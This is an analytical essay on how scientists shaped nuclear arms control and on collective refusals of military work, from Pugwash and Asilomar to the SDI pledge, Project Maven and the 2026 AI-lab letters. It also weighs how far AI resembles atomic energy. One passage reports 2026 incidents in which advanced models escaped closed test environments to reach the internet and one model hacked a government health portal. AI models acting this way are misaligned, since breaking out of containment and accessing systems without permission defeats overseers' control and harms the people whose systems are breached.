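*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992) gives the best-known explanation along Haas's lines. No one had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on theories instead of experience. A group of American physicists, economists and strategists supplied those theories around 1960. Adler argues that officials in Washington adopted the group's ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through scientists' meetings. As Cross points out, the group was American, not transnational,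 but it shaped an international treaty.

The main evidence for Adler's claim is that Soviet scientists and officials changed their minds. When Americans presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the Soviet participants found it hard to take seriously. At a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin indignantly told McNamara that there was nothing wrong with defending one's people. Meanwhile, a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash had been discussing the same arguments. In May 1972, Kosygin's government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

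Matthew Evangelista searched Russian archives for the Soviet side of the story. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he argues that Pugwash and similar networks influenced Soviet policy on test bans and missile defence. He recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the Americans had to work hard to persuade Soviet participants that limits on defence would preserve deterrence. Abrams (2001), in *The End of the Cold War*, praises the book for carefully comparing the networks' influence with other explanations. Abrams was a sympathetic reader, having helped to lead one of the groups it covers, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

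Evangelista also argues that this could work in a dictatorship because a leader whom scientists persuaded could act without asking a parliament. Soviet scientists found it hard to reach the leadership, however. The strongest example is Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1985 to stop Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, which Western disarmament groups, among others, had suggested. Evangelista (1995), in *The Paradox of State Strength*, finds that after 1989 campaigners in Russia could speak more freely but got less done.

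The archival evidence is inconclusive. Evangelista found one document particularly valuable, a September 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group. But Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to make Pugwash sound important. Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant papers are still secret and that informal diplomacy leaves few traces. They are fairly confident that Pugwash affected the climate of opinion, but say only that it may have influenced policy directly. Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev both acknowledged its work, and Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but such tributes are weak evidence of influence because politicians and prize committees lose little by being generous.

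### What the two governments wanted

A sceptic can explain the treaty without assuming that anyone was persuaded. Soviet engineers had built a limited system around Moscow that was expensive and not very good. The United States was ahead in radar and computing, so a treaty that stopped both countries would mainly stop the Americans. The Senate had nearly refused Nixon the money for an American system and might well refuse it next time. On this account, each government traded away a system it was unlikely to complete.

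Nixon and Kissinger claimed that the Soviet Union negotiated only because Safeguard existed. If they were right, the scientists would have prevented the treaty had they won the Senate vote in 1969. The dates give the claim some support, since Gromyko announced in June 1968 that his government was ready to discuss missile defences, three days after the Senate voted to fund Sentinel. But the Soviet government can hardly have settled so large a question in three days, and American officials had been asking for such talks since early 1967. One more vote against Safeguard would have defeated it, and nobody can tell whether the Soviet Union would then have negotiated.

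Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of elaborate models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but very few of how economic pressures did. Their subject was the end of the Cold War, but the complaint also applies to the ABM Treaty of 1972. Adler and Evangelista have shown that Soviet scientists came to accept an American argument against missile defences. This does not establish that Brezhnev signed the treaty because of that argument, since the cost of an arms race in defences might have been enough to persuade him.

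*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a way to combine these accounts. People support arms control because they want fewer weapons, a stable balance, or an advantage over the other side, and the agreements that succeed tend to serve more than one of these purposes. The ABM Treaty served all three. This explanation seems the most convincing, and it leaves the scientists a real but limited role. They worked out why a mutual ban on defences could be good for both countries years before either government wanted one, but they could not make the governments want it.

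The treaty lasted thirty years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop defences in space, and its officials decided that the treaty's limits on development and testing applied only to the conventional technology of 1972. The Soviet government answered that Article V banned developing or testing any system not fixed on land, as the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* explains. The United States withdrew in 2002, according to The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good*. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and the Soviet Union had collapsed a decade earlier. Many of the same physicists, Garwin among them, still thought the defences would not work, but the president no longer needed to listen to them.

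### The price of access

Advisers had influence because officials trusted them to keep disagreements private. A president could use the names of advisers who stayed silent while ignoring their advice, and could replace those who spoke out. Kistiakowsky experienced both. During the Vietnam War he helped design an electronic barrier against infiltration from the North, hoping it would let the United States reduce the fighting. Bridger writes that Kistiakowsky watched military leaders use the work for the opposite purpose. He and a few others resigned without public protest. Many students and younger scientists saw advisers like them as naive or complicit.

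The opponents of Safeguard chose to speak publicly, as did Garwin, who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee and testified in 1970 against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. In 1973 Nixon abolished both the committee and the White House science office. Bridger treats these public disputes as the final provocation. Nixon's staff saw Garwin as an adviser working against the president who had appointed him, though the committee's defenders could fairly say that he had testified as a private citizen and revealed no secrets.

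Pugwash depended on governments too, despite its rule that people attended as individuals. The Soviet and Chinese authorities controlled their delegations. Evangelista notes that American members at times kept in close touch with the White House, because foreign scientists took them more seriously if they could report what they heard to someone in power. The State Department used their government ties to restrain them. In the early 1960s it forbade scientists on the advisory board of the government's disarmament agency from holding separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash. Meanwhile, a Senate subcommittee was examining the conferences for Communist influence.

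Private funding also caused problems. The Cleveland industrialist Cyrus Eaton had paid for the first meeting, at his family home, and was openly friendly with Khrushchev. In September 1960 American newspapers quoted him as saying that "his" next conference would move to Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, calls the report the last straw for the scientists, who needed officials in Washington to believe they were independent.

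Access also affected what people were willing to propose. By the 1960s most American and Soviet members of Pugwash assumed that both countries would keep enough weapons to deter each other, and discussed how to make that safer. The Japanese members still wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, as Russell and Einstein had. Officials in Washington and Moscow were far less likely to listen to the Japanese members, since neither government was considering abolition.

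## The view that refusing the work is what counts

Advisers and campaigners can both be ignored, because somebody else makes the decision. President Johnson's science advisers unanimously told him not to build a missile defence, and he announced one anyway. But a government cannot build a weapon if nobody will work on it. Some people conclude that scientists should focus less on persuading officials and more on agreeing what work they will refuse.

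Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory DeepMind (now part of Google), advising AI researchers to "vote with their feet". Hassabis said researchers were scarce, so each of them had a lot of power. He was describing bargaining power, which a group has when it can impose large losses on the other side for refusing its demands and can withstand its own losses in the dispute.

One person rarely has enough leverage to stop the work by refusing to do it. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. After Hiroshima, Bridger writes, Szilard and a handful of others moved into biology and other fields far from weapons, and the arms race went on. Refusal is more likely to succeed when many people refuse together, and scientists have tried this several times since the 1950s. Each case can be judged by whether the work stopped, moved to other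 people or started again later.

### The Göttingen physicists

In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, described tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. His government wanted them for its new army, the Bundeswehr. According to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, physicists on the government's nuclear commission, including Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, had already tried to stop the plan in private.

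On 12 April, Hahn and seventeen others, including Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957). They explained that a tactical bomb was about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, and they advised West Germany to give up every kind of nuclear weapon. They also promised that none of them would help to make, test or use atomic weapons, but said they would keep working on peaceful atomic energy.

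Adenauer invited several of the eighteen to the chancellery and tried to calm them. That September he won an absolute majority, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the Bundeswehr with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The United States kept the warheads. German air crews still train to drop American bombs under a similar arrangement.

West Germany never built a bomb of its own, so on a generous reading the physicists got half of what they wanted. They can take little credit, because Adenauer had promised his allies in 1954 that West Germany would not make atomic weapons on its soil. Nobody had asked the eighteen to do the work they refused. Their refusal might have mattered if the government had changed its mind, and for a few months in 1957 and 1958 the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, did discuss joint nuclear work with France and Italy. But Charles de Gaulle ended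 those talks after he became French prime minister in June 1958, so their refusal was never tested. Lorenz's dissertation on the eighteen treats the manifesto partly as public relations by people who agreed on the action but had different motives. It worked rather well as publicity, since it helped to start a large protest movement the following year.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out a fairly easy way to join genes from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Many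 laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had planned.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics that they did not already carry
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria

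They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to draw up rules, and called for an international meeting. No one is known to have broken the pause.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause without new rules, but lost the argument. An NIH committee held its first meeting the day after the conference closed. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound everyone who took its money for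 such work.

This is the best result of any campaign covered so far. The biologists asked for a pause, a meeting and federal rules, and got all of them within two years. Even without the pause, the NIH would probably have written rules eventually, but they would have come after the experiments. The public was starting to take notice, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for several months. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, as years of work produced no sign of harm, and a revised version still applies.

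The biologists gave up little, however. They lost about seven months on experiments that most of them intended to do anyway. When members of Congress proposed stricter laws in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and Congress passed none. Critics have also complained that the organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out deliberate misuse. The omission was serious because Soviet biologists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme that would later use genetic engineering to develop weapons, and a voluntary pause could not stop work that outsiders didn't know about.

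### Refusing Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a partly space-based shield against Soviet missiles. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, reopened an argument over missile defence that most physicists thought the 1972 treaty had settled. By early 1985 the Pentagon's SDI office was recruiting university researchers and describing their response as overwhelming.

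That May, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. They argued that anyone who took the money would lend a university's name to a dubious programme just when its backers needed prestigious names to win over Congress. Many signers accepted other military funding, according to Bridger, so they were refusing one programme rather than weapons work in general.

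The pledge spread quickly, reaching more than 40 campuses by October (The Harvard Crimson, *A Commendable Stand*, 1985). By the following May, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today, *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). John Kogut, one of the organisers, later counted 21 Nobel laureates among nearly 7,000 signers (*Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise.

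The refusals had little effect on the SDI office. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, said that most of the signers worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the figures support him. In the first months of 1986 the office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund about a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. A professor who refused a grant therefore made room for another applicant. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

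Most SDI money also went to weapons laboratories and aerospace companies, where few people could sign the pledge. Critics who worked in government and industrial laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to keep SDI to exploratory research, but they did not promise to refuse money. A professor could turn down one funder and still draw a salary. Physics Today explains that laboratory staff had little control over where their funds came from, so for some of them a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign.

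The pledge may have had more effect on Congress. As the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, scientists who merely wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so without saying so publicly. Congress gave Reagan about a quarter less than he requested for 1986 and about a third less for 1987. But it had cut his request for 1985 by about a fifth before the pledge existed, and worry about the federal deficit was growing. SDI spending still rose in these years, but more slowly than Reagan wanted. The signers probably made it easier for sceptical members to vote for cuts they already favoured.

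The pledge also probably did not represent what most physicists thought about the research. A polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, telephoned 549 physicists chosen at random. They called the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21. The signers were refusing to do that research. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer with deep doubts about SDI, urged caution about putting pressure on colleagues (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). Pressure also came from the Pentagon, where Donald Hicks, a senior official, told senators that he was not keen to fund researchers who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

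No American government built Reagan's shield. The technology fell far short and the Soviet Union collapsed, and either would probably have been enough to prevent it without the pledge. The research never stopped. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and narrowed its mission, and the office's successor still runs American missile defence.

### KAIST and Project Maven

AI researchers first refused military work in significant numbers in 2018. That April, about fifty of them announced that they would end all collaboration with KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, which had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They feared the centre would develop lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Belfield counts the boycott as a success because KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons.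 The organisers called off the boycott within days.

KAIST's president also said the university had never planned to build them. If that was true, no work stopped, though the signers did get a public promise they could hold KAIST to. The centre stayed open. The threat worked on the university because its researchers, unlike Hanwha, needed foreign co-authors, visitors and conference invitations.

Around the same time, Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. About 4,000 signed a letter against it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. (Belfield gives 3,000 signatures, perhaps from an earlier count.) The signers wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. In June Google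 announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, which ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms but allowed other military work. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with the new principles.

Google probably wouldn't have done any of this without the protest. Its managers had expected their business with the Pentagon to grow, no rival had forced them out, and no court had ruled against them. Among these refusals, Maven gives the strongest evidence that employees changed a company's decision. It helped the employees that the contract was worth only a few million dollars, so Google lost little money by giving it up.

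The Pentagon continued Maven after Google's contract expired in March 2019. The data company Palantir took over the work, and Maven has since become a core military system. Google stayed away for a few years, then in December 2022 won a share of the $9 billion cloud contract that had replaced JEDI. In 2024, TIME reported, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, but Google kept them. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who had once told researchers to vote with their feet, co-wrote the announcement and cited global competition for leadership in AI.

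### The letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Employees at its competitors Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). More than 200 people had signed by 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026).

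The signers had learned from Maven that if one company refuses, the customer goes to another, so they tried to get all the companies to refuse at once. This failed almost immediately, when the government blacklisted Anthropic on 27 February and OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours. OpenAI said it had kept three limits, including bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After protests from staff and customers, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September.

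Google took two months longer. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent that time trying to stop the deal. Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers left, because a few hard-to-replace people drove its AI work. Turner therefore planned to persuade one of them, chief scientist Jeff Dean, to threaten to leave. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking him to act. He signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner saw no sign that he ever threatened to leave. Dean left Google in August, after the deal, but has not publicly given the deal as his reason.

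On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on a classified network, so it could not enforce any limits it negotiated. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon the same day. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract includes a statement that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording has no legal force. Google has no veto over lawful military decisions, and it agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

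The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, and Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, collected explanations from current and former employees for why the same method had worked in 2018 but failed this time. Layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs. After Maven, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used to organise, and some employees did not even know about the deal. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual and point to what had happened to Anthropic when it refused.

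Another, simpler reason was probably that Google's researchers had little specifically military work to withhold in 2026. For Maven, the Pentagon had wanted Google's engineers to build something, and they could refuse. This time it wanted Gemini, a general-purpose model that already existed and had millions of other customers. The main exception was some work on the safety filters. To put real pressure on Google, its researchers would have had to stop working on Gemini altogether, which very few were prepared to do.

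Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who had signed the April letter, stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract. She used up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Some of her British colleagues are seeking union recognition and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Most of those who signed the 2026 letters carried on working. They had told their employer what they thought of the contract but had not refused any work.

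The earlier refusal still had some effect eight years later. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven and might do so again. The court brief that Dean and others had signed added to their doubts. These doubts may have helped delay the deal, and may also have given Google's managers a reason to show that they would no longer give in to their staff.

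### Pausing one's own experiments and refusing a customer

People who want AI researchers to pause dangerous work often cite Asilomar, and Google's staff often cite Maven. The two cases are less alike than they seem, because the biologists had more control over their work than Google's engineers did. Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to stop certain experiments, and a professor with a grant could choose to do different ones. Google's engineers could not choose the company's customers, so they could only try to make a particular customer too troublesome to keep.

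The biologists also had nobody to undercut them, at least openly. In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them read the same journals and often knew each other. Anyone who broke the pause would have wanted to publish the result, which would have revealed the breach. The NIH paid for much of the work and supported the pause. By contrast, the Pentagon was determined to have military AI and could choose among several suppliers. A company doing classified work could also break a promise to its competitors without their finding out.

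A pause is easier to join than a refusal because it is temporary. Berg's letter asked for a delay until people had met and assessed the risks, and even an ambitious young biologist could accept that. The Maven signers wanted Google to stay out of the business of war permanently, so each year the policy cost Google more in contracts it could not bid for. Unsurprisingly, the company's managers eventually changed the policy.

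The biologists had a much easier problem than the employees do, so it doesn't follow that the employees should copy them. Most of the biologists wanted the research to continue and disagreed only about the precautions. If Berg had asked them to give up recombinant DNA permanently, many would surely have ignored him.

### Does refusal hand the work to less scrupulous people?

The usual objection to refusing is that someone with fewer qualms will do the work instead. The historical record gives this considerable support. During the Vietnam War, students and faculty persuaded several universities to give up military laboratories. MIT cut its formal ties to the Draper Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, and the same research continued there without MIT's oversight. Bridger asks whether the critics had pushed war research further from anyone who might restrain it.

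Some universities were eager for the work. From the late 1960s a Pentagon programme called Project THEMIS spent $88 million on universities in 42 states, choosing departments that had done little defence research. In 1970 Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, told a group of large companies that his students were friendlier to industry than most. He said that by hiring them, the companies could "avoid many of the extremist attitudes" found elsewhere. Northeastern's research contracts grew considerably over the next decade.

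Resignations can also drain away voice, as Hirschman warned, because the people who stay will probably object less to the next contract.

One reply is that finding replacements takes time and money, and that they may do the work worse. This is true in principle, and it would matter most where a few people are irreplaceable, as Turner believed Dean was. But it is hard to find a case in which refusal clearly slowed a weapons programme. SDI had applicants waiting, and Palantir readily took on Maven.

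Another reply is that the argument that somebody else will do the work would excuse almost anything, and that a person can refuse on grounds of conscience while accepting that it will change nothing. Liguori told Biddle that she could no longer stand to work for a company that was going to help kill people. Conscience can justify an individual's decision to leave without evidence that leaving will have any influence, but it cannot show that refusing gives scientists more power than advising or campaigning does.

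The Pentagon objects instead that private companies should not dictate military policy in wartime. Elected governments do have a better claim than engineers to decide how a country fights. But outside conscription they have no general right to an engineer's labour, and if citizens decline to make weapons, the government can still look for others who will.

The most convincing reply is that scrupulous people who stay may have little control over how their work is used. The objection assumes that they would do the work more carefully or stop its worst uses. Kistiakowsky assumed this about his electronic barrier in Vietnam and was wrong. Google's employees have less control than he did. Under the April contract, their company cannot veto a lawful use, and on a classified network they are unlikely ever to learn what the uses are.

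## How far AI resembles atomic energy in 1945

The scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill had several advantages they had not created. The public had just learned of the bomb from its use on two cities. Congress had no atomic energy law to amend, and neither party had a position on the subject. The government owned the whole enterprise, and hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project could explain it. If AI researchers lack these advantages, they may not learn much about their own chances from the victory of 1945.

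### The dispute over the analogy

The heads of AI companies often compare their work with the atomic bomb. According to a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard. Academics use the comparison too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races.

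People who defend the parallel mostly point to how scientists and governments behave. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* draws on the magazine's 1945 issues, which show scientists warning of catastrophe, officials promising prosperity and rival powers unwilling to slow down. Days after Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for an international body to control the bomb. By October, an editorial called world government unfeasible because people feared a possible enemy more than atomic destruction. AI companies and governments now make a similar excuse when they say they cannot slow down while others press ahead.

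A December 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that many of the differences between the nuclear and AI arms races are overstated, and that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The claim about influence fits the campaign over domestic atomic energy law. It fits the hydrogen bomb decision poorly, because the best-placed scientists in the country advised against the bomb and were overruled.

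Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the analogy is misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a powerful model. Gibbons accepts that this comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon does its damage at once, while a released model does harm later, when other people use it maliciously on a large scale.

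Gibbons also points out that people who want to race to develop AI use the same history. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) concludes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that the United States needs one central regulator that encourages commercial development. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

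The analogy with atomic energy can support a crash programme, a light regulator or a worldwide halt, so it cannot settle much by itself. Scientists who want influence would find it more useful to ask which of the conditions of 1945 exist now.

### A danger the public has seen

The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that AI has not yet had its Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action. The closest candidates are the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had got out of closed test environments and reached the internet without permission. On 23 September news emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The incidents alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most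 people's lives and caused no large-scale damage, so the *Foreign Affairs* article argues that they are unlikely to sustain political pressure for long.

Many Americans are still worried about AI. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Forty-eight per cent supported a pause in development, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, though, reports that Americans that month wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

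*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. A senator can therefore agree with the majority about AI and still do nothing, with little risk of losing votes.

Hiroshima gave the atomic scientists instant credibility, since nobody could doubt that they understood the bomb. AI researchers who warn of extinction are describing something that has never happened. But Hiroshima also made the bomb look like the weapon that had won the war, and most Americans did not want to share it. AI has no such prestige to protect it. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Wiblin wants stronger regulation,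 but a slanted question could not explain so wide a gap.

The better precedent for an AI accident may be the fallout that hit the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* in 1954, which started a worldwide argument about nuclear testing even though it came from a test and not an attack. But that accident had visible victims, and AI incidents so far have produced nothing comparable.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event could quickly make strict laws possible, though not necessarily the ones researchers want. The spy story of February 1946 changed the debate over atomic energy almost overnight, and Groves was better prepared for it than the scientists were.

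### Ownership and understanding

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI development and the bomb project polar opposites because the American government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science. Private companies lead AI development, which makes legislation harder. In 1946 Congress could move the atomic programme from one part of the government to another, but an AI law has to restrict firms that can sue, lobby and threaten to take their investment elsewhere.

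Government ownership also worked against the atomic scientists. The government that judged their proposals wanted the bombs, ran the laboratories and could classify what they knew. AI researchers are asking the government to restrain private developers, which it usually finds easier than restraining itself. It has shown that it can do so quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the government is far from independent of AI developers, because the Pentagon is now a large customer for AI and has its own reasons to want fewer limits.

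The atomic scientists were also almost the only people who could explain their subject. In November 1945, a senator who wanted to know how a bomb worked generally had to ask someone from the Manhattan Project. Knowledge of AI is spread across universities, companies and countries, so a senator who dislikes one expert's advice can easily consult another.

Work inside the leading companies is the exception. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research. Outsiders could not have worked this out from published models. To learn how fast such work is going, members of Congress need to hear from the people who do it, much as they needed to hear from physicists in 1945. Those people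 can speak only as far as their employers and the law allow.

### What inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are rare, radioactive and hard to produce. A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these fit on ordinary storage drives. Models can be copied, transferred and adapted, as Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне* explains in its Bulgarian account of the *Foreign Affairs* article. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after that. AI is also useful in nearly every industry, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this generality makes non-proliferation a conceptually flawed model for governing it.

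Computing power is the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use too much electricity to hide easily. Belfield has proposed a scheme modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

Inspectors who counted chips would still have to judge what the operators intended, the same problem that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants met with uranium plants, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one. Methods also improve, so a limit on computing power that is strict one year may be loose the next. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking its models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to follow progress.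 This measures the models more directly, but outsiders would have to trust the companies' figures or get access to check them.

Comparing AI now with nuclear inspection as it later became can exaggerate the contrast. In 1946 nobody had a working system for counting fissile material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years later. Even then, the *Foreign Affairs* article argues, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes because of American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland because of cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway.

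Being able to count uranium therefore did little to help the atomic scientists' campaign. The lack of a similarly countable material in AI is a bigger problem for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development across all the leading developers, because some of those developers are Chinese. Homeland Security News Wire compares China's response to recent calls for a slowdown with the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan. In both cases the weaker power suspected a scheme to preserve the American lead. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Events in 1946 give this argument some support, since the scientists got results from Congress but not from Stalin.

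### How far the experts agree

Hardly any physicist disputed the first two claims in the atomic scientists' slogan, "no secret, no defense, world control", but AI researchers have no equally solid pair of facts to start from.

AI researchers agree that the danger deserves attention. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of a broad consensus that catastrophe is a significant threat. But a researcher who puts the risk at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent could both have signed, and they would probably want very different laws.

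The best-known survey of the field, also from 2023, asked 2,778 AI researchers several questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one that also covered permanent and severe loss of human power, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. The gap suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates than the rest. The audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a similar question, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent, so the results depend heavily on who is asked. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that such speculation distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

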